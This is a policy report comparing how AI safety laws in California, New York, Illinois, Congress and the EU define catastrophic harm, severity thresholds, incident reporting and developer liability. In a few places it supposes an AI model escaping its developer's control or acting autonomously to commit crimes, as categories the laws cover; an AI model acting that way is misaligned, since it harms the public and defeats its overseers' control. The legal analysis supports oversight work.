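# How AI Safety Laws Define Catastrophic Harm, and What the Definitions Capture

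## What a legal definition of catastrophic AI harm consists of

AI safety laws place duties on the companies developing the most capable AI models. Most of the duties concern very large harms, such as those from biological attacks, hacking, or a model that escapes its developer's control, so each law has to define which kinds of harm count and how large they must be. California enacted such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed a third, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois definitions closely track the other two, according to another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act has its own definitions, and a federal bill is before Congress. *Open Problems in AI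 Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition of an AI incident affects what gets monitored and reported, and determines who bears which obligations and liabilities.

Take an invented case. A worker at a water-treatment plant types a question into an AI chatbot about mixing two chemicals. The answer is wrong, the worker follows it, and a cloud of toxic gas injures 55 people. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so at first sight the event counts. On these facts it almost certainly does not. The statute, whose text AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces (AGORA is a database of AI laws), attaches several other conditions to the number, and most definitions of this type have the same six parts:

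1. Severity threshold: the number of casualties or dollars that harm must reach before the definition applies. If five of the 55 went home with nothing worse than sore eyes, 50 serious injuries remain, and the event falls short by one.
2. Unit of counting: the rule that decides whether harms add up as one incident or stay apart as many. Suppose the chatbot gave the same bad answer at two plants, and hurt 30 people at one and 25 at the other. SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident", so neither release may get there.
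3. Qualifying conduct: what the model must have done for the harm to count. The nearest item on California's list is expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon, and a botched mixing job is not a weapon.
4. Causal link: how much the model, or the developer's handling of it, must have had to do with the harm. SB 53 requires a material contribution, which a lawyer would dispute if the worker had also ignored two alarms.
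5. Exclusions: the kinds of information, activity or harm that the law leaves out even when everything else fits. If an old web page gives substantially the same advice, the developer can point to that.
6. Models and developers covered: the systems and companies that the law reaches at all. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a small chatbot inside the plant's control software may well be under that line.

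An event counts only if all six parts of the definition are satisfied. If the worker were instead someone who set out to gas a railway station with guidance from a frontier model, the event would very probably count, even with the same gas and the same 55 patients. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 would not make the plant accident count, because the conduct clause excludes it at any number. People who argue over whether 50 is too high or too low can miss this.

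### Risk and incident

Legislators use definitions of risk to govern planning for harm that could happen, and definitions of incidents to govern reporting of events that have already happened. SB 53 has one of each. Large developers must publish safety plans that address "catastrophic risk", and developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, uses the same two terms and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The terms "systemic risk" and "serious incident" in the EU AI Act roughly correspond to them.

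People applying the two definitions have different evidence. Months before anyone releases gas at the station, the developer's staff have to judge from tests and forecasts whether their model could help with such an attack, when nobody has been hurt and perhaps nobody ever will be. After an attack, the evidence is divided between the hospital, which has the patients, and the developer, which has the conversation with the model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, identify this division as a recurring weakness of reporting rules. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but not see any harm that follows, yet most of the reporting triggers in SB 53 and the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred.

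The two definitions are also linked. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the severity threshold and list of conduct used for planning also apply to reporting this kind of incident. A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material". On a literal reading, harm that nobody could foresee would fall outside this branch however many people it hurt, though a court might read it more generously. Other branches have no casualty threshold. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, the developer has to report it. But if a frontier model stays under control and helps a poisoner who seriously injures 50 people, the event falls outside the branch for materialized risks, because the threshold is *more than* 50. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories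 and records of actual incidents as an open problem in classifying AI incidents, and the legal definitions seem to have the same problem.

### Four legal jobs

A definition does nothing until some other clause of the law uses it. Four uses matter here.

The laws require safety plans and incident reports. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later violations.

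A definition can also allow the government to block a model. The leading example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has circulated a rival draft with a similar threshold, but that draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first.

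The fourth job is to limit liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill is not law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records that the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. A wider definition would give developers more protection under SB 3444, whereas it gives them more duties or more exposure when the definition is used to require plans or reports or to block a model. The bill's severity threshold is 100 deaths or serious injuries. The poisoner at the station had 55 victims, so the developer would be open to an ordinary lawsuit, but it could have claimed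 the protection if he had injured 110.

Drafters often use one definition for several of these purposes. In the FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" underlies the safety plans, the reports, the outside assessments and the emergency orders. This keeps the statute short and gives companies only one term to learn. But the consequences of a mistake differ by purpose. A needless incident report takes some staff time, whereas a needless suspension takes a product away from everyone who relies on it, so one wording seems unlikely to strike the right balance for both.

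### Base rates and two kinds of error

The base rate is how often events of a given size happen, with or without AI. It matters more as AI software spreads into ordinary workplaces, because some model will then have been in use somewhere near most large accidents, including those AI did not cause. A false positive is an event that the definition covers but the law is not aimed at. A false negative is an event that the law is aimed at but the definition leaves out.

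An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose a country has 200 incidents a year that each seriously injure more than 50 people, and 20,000 that injure fewer. People are using AI software in half of each group, which is 100 large incidents and 10,000 small ones. The law is aimed at models that give dangerous help of the sort the poisoner received. Models give such help in two of the large incidents and in three of the small ones, where the plot mostly fails. Investigators always recognize dangerous help, but they also mistakenly find it in 1% of the cases where there was none.

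| Definition | Events it takes in | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 injured, and AI in use | 100 | 2 | 98 | 3 |
| More than 50 injured, and investigators find dangerous help | about 3 | 2 | about 1 | 3 |
| Any injury, and investigators find dangerous help | about 106 | 5 | about 101 | 0 |

The first definition is close to useless, since 98 of its 100 events are accidents in which software was only incidentally present. Adding a conduct clause removes nearly all of them, but the definition still misses the three failed plots, which are arguably the most useful events to hear about because there is still time to act on them. Dropping the severity threshold captures all three, but investigators then have some 10,000 cases to judge, and an error rate of one in a hundred yields about twenty false alarms for every real case. The best argument for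 including a severity threshold in an incident definition is that it keeps the number of events small enough that errors in judging the model's conduct do not outnumber the real cases.

Base rates also matter to definitions of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common risk thresholds for AI companies, uses models that separate the harm expected without AI from the additional harm AI enables. Otherwise, a developer could find its AI model "involved" in a large expected number of deaths that would have occurred anyway.

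### Two ways to fail

Legal scholars have names for the two failures in the table. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered. He found existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" highly over-inclusive and vague, and advised lawmakers to start from the specific risks they want to reduce. Laws built around catastrophic harm more or less follow that advice, but they can still fail in either way, by catching routine accidents or by missing catastrophic danger. A single definition can do both, as the one in the first row of the table does.

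Whether an omission is a failure depends on what the law is for. Gomez and colleagues object that California's numerical thresholds miss moderate harms, such as a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. That would be a serious gap in a general law on AI accidents, but leaving the breach out of a law about catastrophe seems correct, unless the way it happened shows that the model could do something much worse.

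Schuett also says a definition should be precise and easy to apply using the information people normally have, requirements that are in tension with the first two. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that authorities and courts should not need deep technical expertise. A casualty count does well by these standards because a county health officer can produce one in a day or two. "Expert-level assistance" does badly, since someone has to decide what an expert would have known and how much of it the model supplied. But a casualty count doesn't show what the model did, and in the invented country the conduct clause removed 97 of the 98 false positives.

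Leaving a hard term undefined only postpones the work of defining it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized an American proposal whose evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal doesn't define. It cited the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 as a warning. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of which "critical" incidents companies have to report.

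## How American bills and laws define the harm

The first California bill of this kind also left its central term undefined. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, placed duties on developers in order to prevent "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the June version, gives four kinds of it:

1. Someone makes a weapon of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), or uses one, and mass casualties follow.
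2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, in a single incident or over several related ones.
3. A model acting autonomously causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human had done it.
4. Other grave harms to public safety and security occur, of comparable severity to those listed.

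The bill put no number on "mass casualties". The poisoner who gassed a railway station and seriously injured 55 people may or may not have met that test, and the developer could hardly have found out without a court case. The entry for weapons also had no dollar figure. If someone spread anthrax through an office district and nobody died, but the cleanup closed the district for a year, the event could have counted only under the catch-all at the end. A lawyer for the developer would then have asked how to judge whether the harm was "comparable" when the weapons entry set no measurable threshold.

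A catch-all this loose lets a law reach a kind of catastrophe that nobody thought to list, and legislators writing about models that did not yet exist had good reason to doubt that their list was complete. Under SB 1047, though, a developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A company needs a more precise definition to decide whether it may sell a product than to decide what to put in a report.

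The committee's staff called the bill "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed it. The legislature passed it with mass casualties and $500 million still in the definition, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, quotes the part of his veto message where he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His objection was to the evidence behind the whole bill, and the quoted part doesn't indicate how he would have defined catastrophic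 harm. He then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025.

### Bills that settled on 100

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the same month. It kept California's term but replaced almost all of the definition and dropped the catch-all. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

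Putting a number on casualties made the definition much easier to apply, but the drafters did not require the 100 victims to come from one event or say when casualties from separate events could be combined. If the same group released the same nerve agent twice, a month apart, and seriously injured 60 people each time, a prosecutor could plausibly treat the releases as one harm with 120 victims, while the developer would argue that they were two harms with 60 victims each. Like SB 1047, this version of RAISE banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

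Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped the ban and required developers to publish how they assess and manage the largest risks, which the committee called a "light-touch approach". It also changed the term to "catastrophic risk", which the July 2025 version defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Harm to exactly 100 people would therefore have met New York's definition but not California's. SB 53 did specify which harms could be counted together, and it did so broadly, since the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A model that stole $10 million from each of 150 banks over a year would have caused $1.5 billion of losses in one scheme.

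Illinois bill HB 3506 used much the same figures but another term, "critical risk," which it defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

### From 100 to 50

Between July and September 2025, California's legislators lowered the casualty figure in SB 53 from more than 100 to more than 50, apparently without explaining why. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen changes made to the bill since July, but not this one. The list shows how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, so a change that widened it would not have belonged there. But the enacted law opens with sixteen findings about why California needs it, and none gives a reason for choosing 50.

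The bill's supporters may have gotten the lower casualty figure in exchange for concessions elsewhere. In the same round, legislators raised the revenue cutoff for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But a trade is only a guess, and it is just as possible that somebody thought 100 was too many.

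Halving the threshold widened the definition, but legislators also narrowed it with two cuts. They removed "scheme, or course of conduct", which left only "a single incident", and they removed the words that had covered a model merely assisting in a cyberattack. Suppose a hacker uses a frontier model to help shut down a hospital network, directing it at every step, and 120 patients die, more than twice as many as the new threshold requires. The July version would probably have covered this attack. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, almost certainly does not, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight.

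Summaries of the law can also mislead readers about the threshold. The committee's synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths", but the definition counts serious injuries too, so many kinds of disaster could meet it with considerably fewer deaths.

In March 2026 New York's legislators replaced their own definition with California's. The amending bill, in the New York State Senate's text, repeals the whole RAISE article and adds a new one. The new article uses SB 53's term, its two numerical thresholds, its "single incident" wording and its three kinds of conduct. It also drops the ban on deployment and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

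So New York legislators lowered the threshold and weakened what it requires of companies. Under the 2025 text, a company could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of seriously harming 100 people. From January 2027, a company will have to describe and plan for a foreseeable and material risk to 51 people, and report the harm if it occurs. The combination is defensible, since publishing a plan costs far less than withdrawing a product and legislators can reasonably require it at a lower threshold. But the move from 100 to 50 is a poor measure of how strict these laws have become.

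### One wording in three states

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk in full, including its exclusions. It adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the act as going significantly further than the other two states' laws because of this requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety plans and audits only become compulsory a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

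The audits also involve the definition, because a developer must describe in its plan how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. To judge whether the developer has substantially complied, an auditor will need some view of what "catastrophic risk" covers. From 2028, then, someone outside the company will review each year how it has applied the definition, which neither California nor New York requires.

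The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Status | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Harm adds up across | What the definition controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (June 2024 version) | Vetoed 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Related incidents, for cyberattacks | Safety protocols, audits, a ban on release |
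| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced 2026 | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not stated | Safety protocols, incident reports, a ban on deployment |
| SB 53, California (July 2025 version) | Amended before passage | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | Published protocols, incident reports |
| SB 53, as enacted | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Published plans, incident reports |
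| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Published plans, incident reports |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from 1 January 2027, in part from 2028 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Published plans, incident reports, annual audits |
| SB 3444, Illinois | In committee | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not stated | Protection from liability |

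Illinois legislators have had at least four of these definitions before them, including the one in SB 3261, a bill that Anthropic backed. HB 3506 and SB 3444 set the threshold at about 100 people, while SB 315 and SB 3261 (in the Illinois General Assembly's text) set it at more than 50. These numbers probably came from the bills' templates rather than from differing views in the statehouse about how many victims make a catastrophe. SB 3444 follows the wording of RAISE as New York first passed it, and the two bills that use 50 follow SB 53.

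If that is right, the agreement among the three states is weaker evidence that 50 is the correct figure than three separate judgments would be, because California adopted the figure without stating a reason and the other two copied it.

California's law also schedules no review of the figure. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 2027, but this requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk". The state offices that receive incident reports in New York and Illinois must also publish annual reports, from 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, and may recommend changes to any part of the law.

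All three state laws let a developer meet their reporting duties by following a federal standard, if state officials have designated it as substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires equivalent audits. A federal standard that started at 500 deaths ought not to qualify, though those officials would decide. No qualifying federal standard exists yet. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and that a fuller federal framework might qualify later.

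### The line as a shield

All of these laws give developers more duties once a possible harm crosses the threshold. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would instead limit developers' liability for harms above the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's record lists no vote on the bill, which will lapse when the current Assembly ends in January 2027 unless someone revives it.

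SB 3444 defines critical harm almost exactly as RAISE did when first passed, but two small differences protect developers from liability for more kinds of harm. One is that SB 3444 covers conduct that would be a crime of ordinary negligence, while RAISE covered only crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

RAISE and SB 3444 also differ on harm that a human inflicts with a model's help. RAISE excluded such harm unless the developer's part in it was substantial and the human's conduct was foreseeable and preventable. This exclusion favored developers because harm outside the definition created no duties. SB 3444 has no such exclusion, which also favors developers, because they might not have to pay for harm that falls inside its definition.

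The conditions for protection were light. The text printed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to have followed its safety protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, that wording would have protected a developer that abandoned its protocol the day after release. A developer could also have skipped both the protocol and the transparency report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol of its own could have qualified by agreeing to the EU's safety and security requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

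OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice argued that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while getting the technology to people and businesses (Quartz, 2026). In testimony for the bill, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer objected to a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework.

The patchwork argument supports a national law, but a national law need not include a shield. (SB 3444 would at least have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.) Radice's argument is more relevant. Developers who fear a ruinous lawsuit may well hold back useful models. But the exchange is good only if publishing a protocol prevents about as much harm as the threat of lawsuits does, and nobody in the dispute seems to have shown that.

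Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the exchange "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). He argued that developers would get near total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company doing something highly dangerous is typically liable for any resulting harm, whatever its intent. SB 3444 would have required victims to prove intent or recklessness, and Lior expected intent to be very hard to prove where AI is involved.

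Anthropic opposed the bill too. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is a fair enough description for the harms the bill covered, but "all liability" somewhat overstates it. Victims of a smaller disaster could still have sued, and so could victims of a large one that involved neither a weapon nor conduct resembling a crime.

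The incentive SB 3444 creates looks worse than its legal standard, because a merely careless developer would have faced full liability for 99 victims and possibly none for 100. There is a reasonable case for limiting liability when a disaster is too large for any company to pay for, but SB 3444 includes neither a compensation fund nor compulsory insurance, either of which could ensure that victims still get something.

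OpenAI later disavowed the shield. Anthropic had backed SB 3261, which would have required safety and child-protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. According to Munis, the bill would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill with a threshold of 100, SB 3444, and Anthropic supported one with a threshold of 50, SB 3261. The numbers alone don't show which bill was stricter, because lowering the threshold would have had opposite effects in the two bills. It would have extended a developer's duties to smaller disasters under SB 3261, but extended a developer's protection from lawsuits under SB 3444. If the Senate had cut SB 3444's threshold to 50, the developer whose model guided the railway poisoner could have gained protection from lawsuits by his 55 victims.

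### The line as a condition for blocking a model

Members of Congress disagree about when the government may take a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress in autumn 2026, would leave that decision to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill lapses in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would leave it to a federal court. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the bill already before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

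The case for going to court first is serious. An official under political pressure could make a finding on weak evidence, and a judge would make the department show its evidence. The main drawback is delay, and its length depends on whether the court can issue an emergency order within hours or days.

The word "imminent" appears in both texts and may matter more than the judge's role. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a newly released model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. That is strong evidence that the harm could be very large, but weak evidence that it is about to happen, since nobody knows of anyone trying. An official who waits for a known attacker may act too late, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run it), a suspension cannot recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act defines imminent as "present or impending",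 which leaves the Secretary some room to act on the laboratory's result alone, while under Anthropic's draft a judge would have to agree.

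## Serious incidents and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

One death can make an event a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, whereas California's severity threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Article 3(49) of the Act, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses the term for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

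1. A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible.
3. Someone infringes an obligation in EU law whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Article 3(49) does not limit serious incidents to a list of qualifying conduct, and the causal link can be indirect. The hypothetical gas release at the water-treatment plant would probably qualify if even one of its 55 victims were hospitalized. California's law almost certainly excludes the release because nobody was making a weapon.

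Article 73 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs part of a power grid, to report serious incidents. Article 55 puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. An ordinary chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, so if anyone had to report the gas release, it would be the developer of the model behind the chatbot.

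### A definition from product safety

The health part of the definition closely resembles the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which treats an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act uses the same three periods. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* bases its list of serious health harms on official medical device guidance. However, the AI Act omits "might have led", so its definition does not cover near misses that could warn of later harm.

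Device law treats one death as a serious incident because it may reveal a fault in the product. If one of a manufacturer's thousands of nearly identical pacemakers stops and its owner dies, every other pacemaker from the same batch may have the same fault. An inspector who waits for the 51st death could have recalled them after the first. The same applies to software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, since every hospital that buys it runs the same program. A recital of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex, describes incident reports as part of monitoring products after their sale and mentions systems that continue to "learn" while in use.

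The AI Act's definition is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission's draft quotes. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also has a broader category for AI incidents of any severity, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that recent laws tend to use narrower categories tied to harm. The OECD's definition includes only serious violations of human rights, while the AI Act's item on rights omits the word "serious", which appears in its other three items.

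### How the Commission reads "serious" and "irreversible"

The Act defines neither word. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised many of the definition's terms as undefined or vague. The Commission published its draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The draft is unfinished, with dots in brackets where some examples should be. It covers only high-risk systems, but it is still the best evidence of how the Commission understands the two words.

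The health harms in the draft include life-threatening illness, any condition that requires a hospital stay, serious psychological disease, and temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, so a broken wrist would seem to qualify.

The draft's test for a serious disruption of infrastructure is also easy to meet. It lists an imminent threat to life and the destruction of key infrastructure, but also "disruption in social and economic activities", which could describe a bad day on the railways. The word "irreversible" excludes far more. The draft's examples are:

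- damage that requires someone to rebuild physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialized equipment with no ready replacement
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of patient data, civil registries or financial records that nobody can reliably restore
- the permanent loss of a substation, rail junction or similar site that would take years to replace
- the loss of a satellite.

These examples concern how long the damage lasts more than how many people it affects. If a faulty AI system blacked out a whole country for three days without breaking anything, the disruption would be serious but reversible. It would not count as an infrastructure incident, although it would count under the health item if a patient on a ventilator died. A fault that wiped out one small town's civil registry might count as an infrastructure incident. Companies have only two days to report an infrastructure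 incident and may not know by then whether the damage is permanent. Under the draft, they should send an initial report if they are unsure.

The Commission's draft counts an infringement of fundamental rights as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter "on a large scale". This is much narrower than a literal reading of the Act, which could cover a single unlawful refusal of a loan. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. Its reason for the limit is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. Discrimination against one person would therefore not qualify, although an injury to one person would. The draft sets no number of people for "a large scale".

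Of the four harms, the draft gives a figure only for property damage. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If a delivery robot crushes a €400 bicycle, the damage meets both conditions. If a faulty control system does €4 million of damage to a factory that cost €100 million, the loss is only 4% and may not count, though a lawyer could argue that the relevant property is the ruined machine, not the factory. The draft also mentions cultural importance and effects on people's livelihoods, so some losses of 5% or less might still count.

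The draft's criteria for environmental harm draw on the EU's directive on environmental crime. They include the area's condition before the damage and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The two-day deadline also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

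Several exceptions remove much of what the low threshold would otherwise cover. Makers of AI medical devices need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, because medical device law already covers injuries and deaths. The one-death rule therefore does not apply to these devices, although it resembles the rule in medical device law. Under the draft's interpretation, the Act has a similar exception for AI that helps run water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or digital infrastructure, since other EU laws already require operators to report major disruptions.

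On that reading, if an AI safety component at a waterworks failed and poisoned a town, its maker would have to report the failure under Article 73 only if it also infringed fundamental rights. The draft's example of something a maker would still have to report is a system that systematically cuts off low-income areas when it rations electricity. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft at all. These exceptions save companies from reporting the same event twice, but an official who relied on Article 73 reports to learn about dangerous AI would miss many of the worst failures.

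Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it now does. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and the regulation's recitals describe a heavier compliance burden than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

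However, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. In September 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page still gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Article 73 may therefore already formally apply. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems do not apply yet, so in practice the article will probably take effect on the new dates. Even so, a company whose product kills someone before December 2027 would be unwise to assume that it has no duties under Article 73.

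The amendments also changed who receives some reports. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), under the new Article 75(1a) a defined class of providers reports directly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The same deadlines apply to these reports.

### Systemic risk without a number

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products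 that other companies build on a model.

The definition sets no threshold for casualties or financial loss. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes recital 110, which comes closest to giving a scale when it mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The recital guides interpretation but is not binding. A developer that thinks its model could help someone injure 40 people therefore has no legal limit to compare that number with when deciding whether the risk is systemic. It might instead ask whether a much weaker model could give the same help. If so, the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

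The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that, under this test alone, every model near the frontier would count as systemically risky, even one with nearly perfect guardrails. It argues that a model should also have to pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. This reading is sensible, but it means that a definition with no numerical threshold helps decide which developers have duties at all.

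The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes the term more concrete. It is a voluntary code that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. It specifies four systemic risks that signatories must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with making a weapon
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

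California's SB 53 has rough counterparts for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for manipulation. A model that swung a national election with millions of personalized lies might injure nobody and destroy no property, so it would not meet any casualty or dollar threshold. This is a good reason to define systemic risk without numbers. The drawback is that a developer and the AI Office have no figure to cite when they disagree about a risk.

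### When the incident involves a model

Article 55(1)(c) requires these developers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one involving an AI *system*. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that the definition covers only systems.

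The mismatch matters little in the simplest case. If a company builds a medical app on a general-purpose model and the app's advice kills a patient, the definition fits because the app is a system and it has malfunctioned. The model's developer can report what it knows, though it may not hear about the death.

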